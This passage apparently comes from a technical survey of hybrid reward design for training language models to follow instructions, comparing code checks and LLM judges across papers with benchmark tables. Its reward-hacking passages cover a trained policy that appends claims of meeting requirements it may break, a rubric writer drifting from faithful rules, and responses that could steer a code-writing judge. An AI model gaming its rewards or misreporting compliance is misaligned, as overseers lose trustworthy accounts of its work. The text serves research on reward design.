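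*SAW* (2026) handles differences in scale by weighting each signal according to its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Multiplying all of a judge's scores by ten therefore leaves its weight unchanged. The coefficient is computed over the whole batch, which averages out differences in difficulty between prompts. For pass-or-fail checks, it gives more weight to requirements that are rarely met. It is 3 if a tenth of responses pass and 0.33 if nine tenths do, whereas the variance is 0.09 in both cases. This helps the policy learn from rare successes, but it also gives a large weight to a faulty check that almost no response passes.

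Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum altogether. They point out that it can give the same reward to different patterns of passes and failures, as with letters B and C. Their method borrows item response theory from educational testing, where a statistical model estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty. A small network predicts two properties of each criterion from its text: its difficulty b, and its discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality z then passes with probability

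P = Φ(a(z − b))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of z that best explains all of a response's verdicts, combined with a prior assumption that quality is normally distributed. Meeting an additional criterion always raises this reward if everything else stays the same. The paper also proves that, under this model, no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality once two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination.

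With discrimination held equal, the method separated 83 percent of medical response pairs and 39 percent of science response pairs in which both responses had met the same number of criteria. Policies trained with it met on average 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than policies trained with fixed points, in one run per condition. A judge gave all the verdicts.

The method assumes that every criterion reflects a single underlying quality, so a better response is more likely to pass each one. This is reasonable for a medical answer, where knowledge helps with most criteria. It is doubtful for the cover letter, because extra sentences can make the letter warmer but push it over the word limit. When requirements compete like this, no single quality explains the verdicts, and the inferred reward may hide the trade-off.

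### Training on one signal at a time

In STAIF, published in July 2026, Hong and colleagues keep the two signals separate by training a model first on open-ended requirements and then on checkable ones. They argue that a joint objective blurs the clear pass-or-fail result of a code check and is too coarse for distinctions of style.

The first stage uses a variant of DPO with one preferred response and three worse ones. A language model writes the preferred response to the full instruction, and the worse ones to altered versions that omit half of the open-ended requirements, omit all of them, or reverse their meaning. For the cover letter, these could be a request without the warm tone, a request without the tone or the career break, and a request for a cold letter that treats the break as a weakness. Training raises the probability that the preferred response wins against all three:

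P(preferred wins) = exp(r₊) / (exp(r₊) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

Here r is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The second stage uses GRPO, and its reward is the fraction of code checks passed.

The table shows strict per-prompt scores on IFEval and IFBench (Pyatkin). For CFBench, which a judge grades, it shows the share of instructions with every requirement met.

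| Model | IFEval | IFBench (Pyatkin) | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 69.4 | 24.4 | 44 |
| First stage only | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 |
| Second stage only | 80.2 | 37.8 | 45 |
| Both stages | 87.0 | 44.2 | 51 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT, before training | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
| First stage only | 80.1 | 35.0 | 33 |
| Second stage only | 85.1 | 42.2 | 33 |
| Both stages | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

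Each stage helps, and using both helps most. The first stage raises IFEval scores by 10 to 12 points, which is surprising because its preferred and worse responses differ only in how well they meet open-ended requirements, while IFEval tests only checkable ones. This may be because the preferred responses come from stronger models (GPT-4.1 for English and Doubao 1.8 for Chinese) and have also passed the code checks, so the model also learns from them as examples.

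Hong and colleagues compare these results with those of VerIF, which trains on both signals at once. Starting from the same Tülu model, VerIF scores 84.5 on IFEval, 23.5 on IFBench (Pyatkin) and 33 on CFBench. STAIF leads by almost 27 points on IFBench (Pyatkin), but the two differ in training data as well as method. STAIF uses about 31,000 instructions, 70 percent of them in Chinese, and VerIF uses 22,000 English ones.

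A comparison on STAIF's own data, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, isolates the effect of separating the signals more closely.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench (Pyatkin) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all requirements | 79.1 | 36.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on all requirements | 81.6 | 41.3 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning, both on all requirements | 84.5 | 41.1 |
| STAIF | 87.0 | 44.2 |

Applying the two methods one after the other to all requirements accounts for 15.1 of STAIF's 17.6-point gain on IFEval and 16.7 of its 19.8-point gain on IFBench (Pyatkin). Assigning each kind of requirement to its own stage adds the remaining 2.5 and 3.1 points. Each result comes from a single run, so these smaller differences are uncertain. Both benchmarks test only checkable requirements, so the comparison doesn't show whether separating the requirements helps with tone or content.

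Separate stages remove the need to choose weights, but the length of each stage and its learning rate determine the balance. The second stage also has no reward for warmth. For the four letters, it gives A and C an advantage of +0.82 each, B zero and D −1.63, so it reinforces the cold letter as strongly as the warm one. Only the first stage's training and any penalty for drifting from the resulting model protect the tone. In STAIF's results, adding the second stage still raised CFBench scores by five points for Qwen and two for Tülu, though it raised scores on the code-graded benchmarks much more.

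## Judges that run code while scoring

VerIF and RLCF have their code checks ready before they score any response. A language model can instead write and run the checks after it receives the response.

### RewardAgent

Peng and colleagues took a first step in this direction in February 2025 with RewardAgent, described in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. It scores a response through a chain of language-model calls. First, a router reads the instruction and decides whether to check constraints, facts, both or neither. For the cover letter, it should choose constraints. The next call lists the checkable requirements, and further calls write a Python function for each one. If a function crashes, the model uses the code and the error message to rewrite it.

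Each function returns 0 or 1. RewardAgent adds their average, with equal weight, to the score from ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. A letter that passes two of its three code checks gets 0.67 plus its ArmoRM score. No call checks for the warm tone or the career break, so these two requirements affect the reward only through ArmoRM's overall score.

On IFBench (Peng), ArmoRM alone picks the better response in 63 percent of pairs, compared with 75.5 percent for RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini. The gain is largest when the worse response breaks only one requirement, where accuracy rises from 59.5 to 78.0 percent. Running only the constraint check on every pair gives 77.5 percent, so the router's choices lower accuracy slightly.

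Peng and colleagues also used RewardAgent to choose DPO pairs for Zephyr-7B, a small open model. When the pairs came from Zephyr's own responses, the model's IFEval score rose from 43.3 to 58.2, compared with 52.7 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. When the pairs came from other models' responses, the gap was smaller, with scores of 59.4 for RewardAgent and 58.6 for ArmoRM.

RewardAgent generates each function from a prompt that contains the instruction and one requirement, but not the response. It could therefore save the functions and reuse them as fixed checks for every response to the same instruction. In the next two systems, the judge reads the response before deciding whether to write a program.

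### Learning when to run code

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces TIR-Judge, a judge trained with a variant of GRPO. The judge can alternate between reasoning and running Python up to three times. A correct verdict earns the full reward only if the judge's code runs without errors, the judge stays within the three-run limit, and its output has the right format. Otherwise, a correct verdict earns a tenth of the reward. On safety and general chat prompts, the judge must also run no code to earn the full reward.

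Without this training, access to Python made the small model Qwen3-8B a worse judge. Its accuracy on IFBench (Peng) fell from 61.3 to 52.5 percent when it compared two responses side by side, and from 55.9 to 27.1 percent when it scored each response separately. The syntax error rate was only about 5 percent, so syntax errors can't explain the whole drop. After training, the best 8-billion-parameter version reached 74.3 percent side by side and 68.4 percent with separate scores. RewardAgent, which Xu and colleagues rebuilt on Qwen3, reached 67.0 percent side by side.

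Another judge, trained on the same data but with code execution disabled, isolates the effect of code. The judge with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety. This supports using code to check requirements like the word limit, but not to judge a warm tone.

### ReVeR's rubric and judge

ReVeR, which Liu and Wang released in October 2026, has two models with 4 billion parameters each. One writes a rubric for the instruction, and the other judges responses against it.

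The rubric writer receives only the instruction. It first reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding and how a response could fail while looking relevant. It then writes about five criteria on average and labels each one as a mandatory hard rule or a graded principle. The same rubric applies to every response to the instruction.

These labels don't determine whether the judge uses code. Even if making the case for the career break is a hard rule, the judge has to assess it by reading.

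The judge scores one response at a time. Under its prompt, it may use Python only for mechanical checks, such as counts, forbidden words and valid formats, and should put them all in one program. It may run up to three programs, each limited to three seconds, with the extra runs reserved for repairing a failed program or following up on a result. If no program succeeds, the judge must finish scoring by reading the response, state which result is missing and not claim to have verified it. When the judge lacks enough evidence about a hard rule, it counts the rule as violated.

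Both models learned by imitating a larger teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Liu and Wang started with 41,388 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The teacher wrote a rubric from the instruction and judged the two responses separately, without seeing which was preferred. Liu and Wang kept its output only if the preferred response scored higher, which left 30,310 examples. In most of the discarded examples, the teacher had scored the rejected response higher.

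This filter removes many bad judgments, but it doesn't check the programs directly. A faulty word counter passes if the preferred response still wins. The teacher's programs also crashed or timed out in 29 percent of the cases where it ran one, and it couldn't repair them because it had only one attempt.

### How accurate ReVeR is

The table compares ReVeR with three other kinds of judge. Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM write a rubric and then compare two responses, without code. RRM is a much larger judge that reasons in text. TIR-Judge runs code but has no rubric. "ReVeR, imitation only" is the version described so far, and "ReVeR, with RL" adds reinforcement learning for the rubric writer. All values are percentages of correct choices.

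| Reward model | IFEval pairs | IFBench (Peng) | RewardBench 2, PreciseIF | RubricBench, instruction following | Mean of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 70.7 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 51.5 | 57.0 |
| ReVeR, imitation only | 81.4 | 73.8 | 51.5 | 61.0 | 68.1 |
| ReVeR, with RL | 83.3 | 75.9 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (teacher) | 82.2 | 73.4 | 53.1 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
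| Rubric-RM-8B | 67.0 | 65.4 | 34.4 | 53.7 | 63.9 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 70.8 | 65.9 | 41.9 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| RRM-32B | 60.2 | 60.8 | 34.4 | 46.3 | 65.8 |
| TIR-Judge-8B | 83.0 | 68.4 | – | – | – |

ReVeR's advantage is in instruction following. On general chat, 32-billion-parameter judges do better, scoring up to 95.3 percent on one test against ReVeR's 85.4. On the IFEval pairs, ReVeR matches TIR-Judge. Liu and Wang's comparison doesn't include a PreciseIF score for TIR-Judge, but Xu and colleagues report 58.1 percent for an 8-billion-parameter version that sees all the responses at once. This is slightly higher than ReVeR's 55.0, although seeing all the responses together is a different task from scoring them separately.

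The results don't show how much code contributes, because Liu and Wang didn't test ReVeR with Python disabled. ReVeR's 11-point gain over the untrained Qwen3.5-4B reflects the training, since both had the same access to Python. TIR-Judge's text-only version remains the closest controlled test of code's contribution.

In one published example, the instruction asks for the letter p at least 15 times, and the two responses contain it 16 and 13 times. ReVeR counted the letters with a program and chose the correct response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had written the same rule but chose the wrong response in all six of its comparisons, and in one of them it judged that only the response with 13 met the rule.

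A judge that can run Python can still check a response incorrectly. Liu and Wang sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each IFEval prompt and used ReVeR to select the best. This raised the IFEval score by 9.8 points, whereas selecting with IFEval's own programs raised it by 14.6. ReVeR therefore achieved 67 percent of the possible gain, compared with 41 percent for the next-best method. Since programs can check every requirement in IFEval, the remaining third comes from errors in ReVeR's rubrics, programs or verdicts.

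### Training with ReVeR

Liu and Wang then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward. For DPO, they used the reward to pick the best and worst of eight responses. For GRPO, they used it to score six responses per prompt. MulDimIF, like IFEval, tests compliance with constraints, and Arena-Hard tests difficult general requests by comparing answers. The mean covers the four benchmarks.

| Reward | IFEval, per prompt, strict | IFBench (Pyatkin) | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard | Mean |
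|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.1 | 33.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.9 |
| DPO, Rubric-RM | 72.6 | 35.0 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 55.1 |
| DPO, Rubric-ARM | 73.9 | 34.0 | 54.4 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| DPO, ReVeR, imitation only | 77.1 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 54.2 | 57.9 |
| DPO, ReVeR, with RL | 76.7 | 36.4 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 57.4 |
| GRPO, Rubric-RM | 75.0 | 34.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| GRPO, Rubric-ARM | 63.4 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 51.8 |
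| GRPO, ReVeR, imitation only | 76.0 | 34.0 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 56.6 |
| GRPO, ReVeR, with RL | 76.0 | 37.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 57.4 |

ReVeR gives the highest mean scores under both methods, but its gains on IFBench (Pyatkin) are small, between 0.3 and 4.1 points. STAIF, which uses fixed code checks, raised the same starting model by almost 20 points on that benchmark. STAIF used different training data, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the two architectures. Liu and Wang trained each model only once, so differences of about a point between their rewards are uncertain.

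### Better rankings from less faithful rubrics

In ReVeR's reinforcement-learning stage, the judge stays fixed and the rubric writer receives a reward of 1 whenever its rubric leads the judge to score the preferred response higher. This training raised mean accuracy by one point, but the rubrics became less like those written by experts.

Liu and Wang measured the similarity as an F1 score on RubricBench, where experts wrote a rubric for each prompt from the instruction alone. The score combines the share of expert criteria that the generated rubric covers with the share of its own criteria that match an expert's. It fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on instruction-following prompts and from 32.1 to 27.0 on chat prompts. A language model may have missed some matches between differently worded criteria, but some criteria did drop out, including writing entirely in Spanish, using only capital letters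 and placing exactly six asterisks before the summary. Principles about general qualities such as accuracy replaced many of the explicit rules.

The cause is that the rubric writer gets no reward for a tie. Two responses tie if both meet every hard rule, whereas a principle scored from 0 to 100 nearly always separates them. Training therefore favoured principles, and the share of hard rules on instruction-following prompts fell from 66 to 53 percent. Principles were also less reliable on these prompts, where the retrained version was right on 47 percent of the pairs that principles decided and 77 percent of those that hard rules decided.

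For the cover letter, a rubric writer trained this way might replace the ban on bullet points with a principle about readable layout. The rubric would then contain no bullet rule for the judge to check with code. On MulDimIF, the policies trained with the original rubrics scored two to three points higher under both DPO and GRPO.

### Responses that claim to comply

Rubric-ARM has the highest mean accuracy of the side-by-side rubric models, but training with it under GRPO produced the worst policy in the comparison. That policy scored almost nine points lower than its starting model on IFEval and nine points higher on Arena-Hard. Most of the Arena-Hard gain disappeared after correcting for style.

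The policy had learned to add assurances to its answers. Of its 541 IFEval responses, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to meet the requirements. The starting model's counts were 10 and 1. These endings can themselves break a requirement. For example, adding "This letter respects the 150-word limit" to a cover letter could put it over the limit. The policy regained 12 points under IFEval's loose scoring, which can ignore the first or last line and formatting marks, so many of the failures came from text around the answer.

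The policies trained with ReVeR made at most two explicit claims each. Liu and Wang point out that a judge without tools can assess such a claim only by reading, whereas a program's word count doesn't depend on any claim in the response. This is a plausible benefit of code, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Rubric-RM doesn't run code, yet its policy made only one explicit claim. The rewards also differ in their rubrics and training data, and in whether they compare responses side by side.

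### Fixed checks or a new program for each response

A fixed check takes some model calls to write, but then needs almost no compute to run. ReVeR's judge needs at least one call per response. Its GRPO runs scored 240 responses per step, and the teacher's judging traces had a median length of about 3,100 tokens. At that length, each step would require roughly 740,000 tokens of judging. Fixed checks wouldn't eliminate all of this judging, because a judge still has to read each letter for its tone. Running code doesn't have to make a judge slow. Xu and colleagues found TIR-Judge more efficient than the judges they compared it with, which they attribute to training it on short traces with few program runs.

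Fixed checks are more consistent than code a judge writes while scoring. Suppose two letters each have 149 words by Python's `split()`, including three hyphenated words. If the judge uses `split()` for one letter and `\w+` for the other, the first meets the word limit with 149 and the second exceeds it with 152. GRPO would then reinforce the first letter over the second because the judge counted their words differently. ReVeR's shared rubric fixes the wording of each rule, but not how the code counts.

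However, a fixed check makes the same errors every time, so a policy can learn to exploit them. In the arithmetic experiment with the trigger word "python", exploitation stopped when the trigger worked only half the time. Programs that vary between responses could similarly make errors harder to exploit, unless the judge always writes the same faulty line. Liu and Wang don't report how often their judge's programs disagree.

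Developers can also inspect and test fixed checks before using them in training. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets, that runs each check on cases that should pass, cases that should fail and near misses. The system accepts a repair to a check only if the check still handles every case it previously got right. The checks then stay frozen while the system improves its outputs, so a higher score can't come from a change in the standard. However, language models supply the reference answers for the test cases, so a wrong answer can persist, and the researchers didn't test the checks in reinforcement learning.

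ReVeR's judge records its programs, their outputs and its explanations. These records help a developer investigate a verdict, but by then the verdict may already have influenced the policy.

Code that crashes is easier to repair during scoring. If a fixed check crashes on an unusual letter, the training software has to count the requirement as violated or ignore it, whereas ReVeR's judge can read the error and try again. If each attempt failed independently at the teacher's rate of 29 percent, all three would fail in 2.4 percent of cases. The real figure is probably higher, because a letter that breaks one program may break the next. Retries also don't help when a program runs but returns the wrong count.

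One such error, miscopying the response, is specific to this design. In the published example, the program begins with the text of the response, so the judge apparently has to copy all of it before counting the words. If the judge drops a word, the count changes. A fixed check avoids this error because it receives the original text directly.

A judge that sees the response can adapt its program to it, for example by leaving an address block out of the word count or recognizing bullets that start with an en dash. But the policy's text can then influence how the judge checks it. The policy might label the last paragraph of a letter as a note outside the word limit, and the judge might then leave it out of the count.

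The benefits of adapting are clearer when a task produces files. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers on 2,464 criteria for investment-banking work, including spreadsheets and presentations. Its judge, Gandalf, chooses which files to open and which checks to run. With one model, Gandalf found unmet criteria about as well as the best verifier with a predefined procedure (F1 of 0.864 against 0.852) at a fifth of the cost. It also had access to the working environment and expert guidance, so the result isn't due to flexible checking alone. A cover letter, by contrast, is a single piece of text, and the instruction already specifies most of what a program must check.

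A system can also write programs as needed and store them for reuse. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent that searches a library for a suitable scoring tool and creates one if none fits. Each new program must pass a code review and a trial run before it enters the library. The method used about 80 percent fewer API tokens than having GPT-5 judge every response. The experiments covered mathematics, programming, translation and general chat, but not instructions with several constraints. A stored word counter could serve thousands of such instructions if it took the word limit as a parameter, and it would treat hyphens the same way in all of them.

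## What training on a hybrid reward changes

Rubric-ARM picked the better response more often than the other side-by-side rubric model but trained the worst policy, so a hybrid reward's accuracy doesn't show how well it trains a model. Three studies trained models on fixed code checks combined with a judge, then removed parts of the reward to measure what each part contributes.

| | VerIF | RLCF | Weng and colleagues |
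|---|---|---|---|
| First released | June 2025 | July 2025 | May 2026 |
| Models trained | Tülu 3 SFT (8B), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B (base) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B, GLM-4.7-Flash, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Instructions | 22,000 with back-translated requirements | 130,000 from real conversations, before filtering | 13,000 (instruction following, writing, decisions) |
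| Algorithm | GRPO | DPO | GSPO |
| Judge | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Repeated training | Not reported | Not reported | Probably not |

GSPO is a relative of GRPO that uses the probability of a whole response instead of single tokens. Weng and colleagues report means and standard deviations over three runs. The three runs are probably repeated evaluations of the same model, because the untrained models also have means and standard deviations, and each trained model has only one compute figure.

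### VerIF's gains

Peng and colleagues first tested whether their two models already wrote compliant responses sometimes, since reinforcement learning mainly makes such responses more frequent. The share of IFEval prompts that a model solved at least once was over 20 percent higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one.

They then trained both models with VerIF. Tülu 3 SFT is an early stage of Tülu 3, trained only by imitation. The finished Tülu 3 is a useful comparison because it also started from Tülu 3 SFT, but was trained with about 271,000 DPO pairs and reinforcement learning with code checks.

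| Benchmark | Tülu 3 SFT | With VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | With VerIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, per prompt, strict | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 | 59.9 | 75.6 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| SysBench | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 | 16.9 | 26.5 |
| FollowBench, soft satisfaction rate | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 61.0 |
| CFBench | 32 | 42 | 43 | 37 | 44 |

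Multi-IF tests instruction following in several languages over several turns of conversation, and SysBench tests compliance with system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. VerInstruct contains only single-turn English instructions, so these gains show some transfer to new settings. The finished Tülu 3 still scores slightly higher on FollowBench and CFBench, the two benchmarks with the widest range of open-ended requirements.

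The IFEval figure is somewhat optimistic because Peng and colleagues used IFEval to select the model as well as to evaluate it. According to their appendix, they saved the model every 20 steps and kept the version with the best IFEval score, usually from the first 200 steps. With 541 prompts, a score near 84 percent also has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Neither problem could explain a 16-point gain, but both matter for the smaller differences between versions of the reward.

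The training did little harm to general abilities. Tülu 3 SFT improved from 78.8 to 83.4 percent on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and stayed within half a point on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 7.9 to 22.0 percent, far below the finished Tülu 3's 39.9. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell by about a point on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on olympiad mathematics, but gained almost 11 points on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Peng and colleagues think the training did little harm because reinforcement learning strengthens patterns a model already has, whereas imitation is more likely to overwrite them.

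### Removing the code or the judge

The table compares four versions of the reward, each used to train Tülu 3 SFT, to show how much each component contributes. The last two columns come from the November 2025 published paper and the June 2025 preprint, which report different CFBench results.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench, November | CFBench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32 | 63 |
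| Code and judge (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42 | 72 |
| Judge for all requirements | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41 | 70 |
| Judge for open-ended requirements only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39 | 73 |
| Code for checkable requirements only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32 | 59 |

Training with a judge that checks everything achieves 83 percent of VerIF's gain on IFEval, although the pilot test found QwQ-32B weak on checkable requirements. This fits the earlier calculation that even a lenient judge can provide a usable signal. The 2.8-point gap is less than twice the standard error of either score, so a single run per version is weak evidence of a real difference. VerIF also leads on Multi-IF and both versions of CFBench, which makes it more likely that the code checks help.

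Rewarding only the open-ended requirements raised the IFEval score more than rewarding only the checkable ones, even though IFEval contains no open-ended requirements. One possible reason is that some of VerInstruct's judged requirements resemble IFEval's, such as forbidden words, paragraph counts and fixed closing sentences. Another is that the code-only reward leaves out most of each instruction's requirements, which Peng and colleagues give as the likely cause of its poor results.

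On CFBench, the code-only reward lowered the score by four points in the paper's June version and brought no gain in the November version. The results for the judge also differ between versions. Training without any reward for checkable requirements scored one point above the full method in June but three points below it in November. All the CFBench scores fell between the two versions, including GPT-4o's from 80 to 67, which suggests that the metric or the grading changed. The November figures favour the full reward, but a ranking that depends on such a change is fragile.

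The choice of judge affected the results more than the code did.

| Judge used alongside code | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42 |
| IF-Verifier-7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without further training | 77.1 | 49.0 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.9 | 48.5 | 38 |

In VerIF, replacing QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, while removing the code checks and having QwQ-32B check everything lowered it by 2.8. The 72-billion-parameter model also did no better than a reasoning model a tenth of its size. Both results may be specific to VerIF's single-pass judging.

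### RLCF and the mixed evidence on programs

VerIF's results suggest that adding code is at worst harmless, but RLCF's results are less favourable. RLCF raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hard satisfaction rate on FollowBench from 71.4 to 75.3 percent and its Arena-Hard score from 51.3 to 54.6, but barely changed its strict IFEval score.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares this with other ways of choosing the better response. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered the FollowBench rate to 70.3 percent and the strict IFEval score from 72.5 to 68.9, so RLCF's advantage doesn't come from the larger model's judgment alone. Training with Skywork, a reward model trained on human preferences, produced a higher win rate on AlpacaEval than RLCF (44.8 against 36.2 percent) but lowered the FollowBench rate to 69.5 and IFEval to 68.0. RLCF was the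 only method that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The NeurIPS version adds that RLCF improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct when another model wrote the training responses.

The next table shows FollowBench's hard satisfaction rate by type of requirement, with one component of the reward removed at a time. Content requirements narrow what an answer may be about, and situation requirements set a scenario.

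| Reward | Content | Format | Style | Situation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.0 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Judge and programs (RLCF) | 66.4 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Judge only | 55.2 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
| Programs only | 59.2 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 73.6 |

The full reward has the best mean, but all of its lead over the judge alone comes from content. Across the other three types, the judge alone averages 80.0 percent and the full reward 78.2. Adding programs lowered the format score by 4.7 points and raised the content score by 11.2. The division of labour would suggest the opposite, since programs are supposed to help with format and can't check content.

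On the base model, which had no prior instruction training, programs did more harm.

| Reward | FollowBench, hard satisfaction rate | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B base) | 38.8 | 19.6 | 9.4 |
| Judge and programs | 51.7 | 19.4 | 10.5 |
| Judge only | 55.3 | 23.1 | 13.9 |

The FollowBench gap was widest for instructions with five added constraints, where the model scored 28.3 percent when trained with programs and 36.3 percent when trained without them. With one constraint, the two versions scored almost the same. A model trained only to imitate WildChat responses scored 55.8 percent overall, and neither form of RLCF beat that score.

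The paper calls it unsurprising that a judge helps with format and style, but does not explain why programs make the format results worse. The following explanations are conjecture.

Chance could explain much of the pattern on the instruction-tuned model. The reported percentages are consistent with 125 content instructions and 150 format instructions, in which case the differences would be only 14 content instructions and 7 format instructions. If the instructions were independent, the standard errors of those differences would be about 6 percentage points for content and 5.5 for format. The content results also changed markedly when training used fewer judge samples, so they seem sensitive to small changes in the procedure.

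Faulty programs are another possible explanation. RLCF doesn't test its programs, and each one supplies half the score for its item. A program that checks a format requirement incorrectly can therefore narrow or reverse a gap between responses that the judge scored correctly. Code may have helped in VerIF because its programs check simpler requirements, many of them generated by Python scripts, and because Peng and colleagues inspected the programs by hand.

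The base model's performance may have suffered more because it writes more broken text. RLCF samples responses at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely words more common, and an untuned model is more likely to produce gibberish. A program can give such text full marks for an item, as with the garbled Spanish translation, so averaging the two scores would leave the text with about half marks even if the judge gave it zero.

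Programs also change which pairs enter the training set, because their scores of 0 or 100 create the large differences on single checklist items that RLCF's filter favours. In the paper's test, filtering by the overall score instead produced almost the same results unless it discarded most of the data, which makes it less likely that this change in selection explains the programs' effect on results.

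There should also be few programs, which makes any explanation based on them harder to accept. If the model deferred 95 percent of the time, as the prompt advised, programs affected only a small share of items, and an 11-point change in content scores would be a surprisingly large effect.

### Weng and colleagues' four models

Weng and colleagues took about 5,000 prompts from VerInstruct and about 5,000 from a collection of writing tasks, and generated another 3,000 that require a decision under uncertainty. They trained for about 800 steps with 32 prompts per step, so each prompt appeared about twice. Their reward combines a rubric score, an overall score and code checks.

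| Model | IFEval, per prompt, strict | IFBench (Pyatkin) | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 → 69.2 (+12.1) | 13.4 → 21.3 (+7.9) | 2.7 → 4.1 (+1.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 → 86.5 (+3.1) | 29.4 → 35.9 (+6.5) | 14.7 → 22.0 (+7.3) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 → 89.8 (+6.3) | 50.8 → 57.3 (+6.5) | 28.3 → 47.8 (+19.5) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 → 87.5 (+2.1) | 35.9 → 39.3 (+3.4) | 30.6 → 38.5 (+7.9) |

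All four models also improved on two writing benchmarks. The gains are larger than the reported standard deviations, but those deviations probably don't include the variation between training runs. On three mathematics and science tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores changed by less than a point, while GLM-4.7-Flash's rose by 0.6 to 7.1 points.

The ablation uses the weakest of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and changes only the reward.

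| Reward | IFEval | IFBench (Pyatkin) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The overall score alone raised IFEval to 64.6, about as much as the rubric did, but it raised WritingBench only to 53.2. Combining the two improved on the rubric's results by 0.4 to 1 point. Adding code checks raised IFEval by 3.5 points, IFBench (Pyatkin) by 2.0 and WritingBench by 0.9. The WritingBench gain is a little surprising, because few writing prompts have requirements that code can check, but it is small enough to be noise.

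Code accounts for 29 percent of the full reward's gain on IFEval, compared with 17 percent in VerIF when the judge checks everything. In both studies, most of the gain came from judges, even though IFEval is graded by code. Weng and colleagues didn't train with code alone, arguing that their checks cover only surface requirements. They also didn't combine code with just one of the judge's scores, so the ablation shows what code adds to the judge's two scores but not whether it could replace either of them.

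Training with the Skywork reward model raised the writing score but lowered the IFEval score. In the RLCF experiments, it also lowered the strict IFEval score and raised the AlpacaEval win rate. The two studies used different starting models and algorithms, and both indicate that learned preferences alone don't teach a model to keep to a word limit.

Another team started from the same Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained Rubicon-Preview on rubrics. In Weng and colleagues' tests, Rubicon-Preview scored slightly higher than their own model on Arena-Hard v2.0 (39.2 against 38.5) but lower than the starting model on IFEval (82.7 against 85.4). The two trained models differed in data and settings as well as rewards, so the lack of code checks in Rubicon-Preview's training is only one possible cause of its lower IFEval score.

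### Use in laboratories' training

According to Weng and colleagues, three technical reports together suggest that rubric-guided, generative and programmatic rewards are relevant in practice to large-scale training: Moonshot AI's on Kimi K2 (2025), DeepSeek's on DeepSeek-V4 (2026) and Xiaomi's on MiMo-V2-Flash (2026). This indicates that the components of hybrid rewards are used beyond small academic models. It doesn't establish whether any of the three developers combines code checks and a judge's scores into one reward for instruction following, or how much their models gain from doing so.

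### Familiar checks and unfamiliar ones

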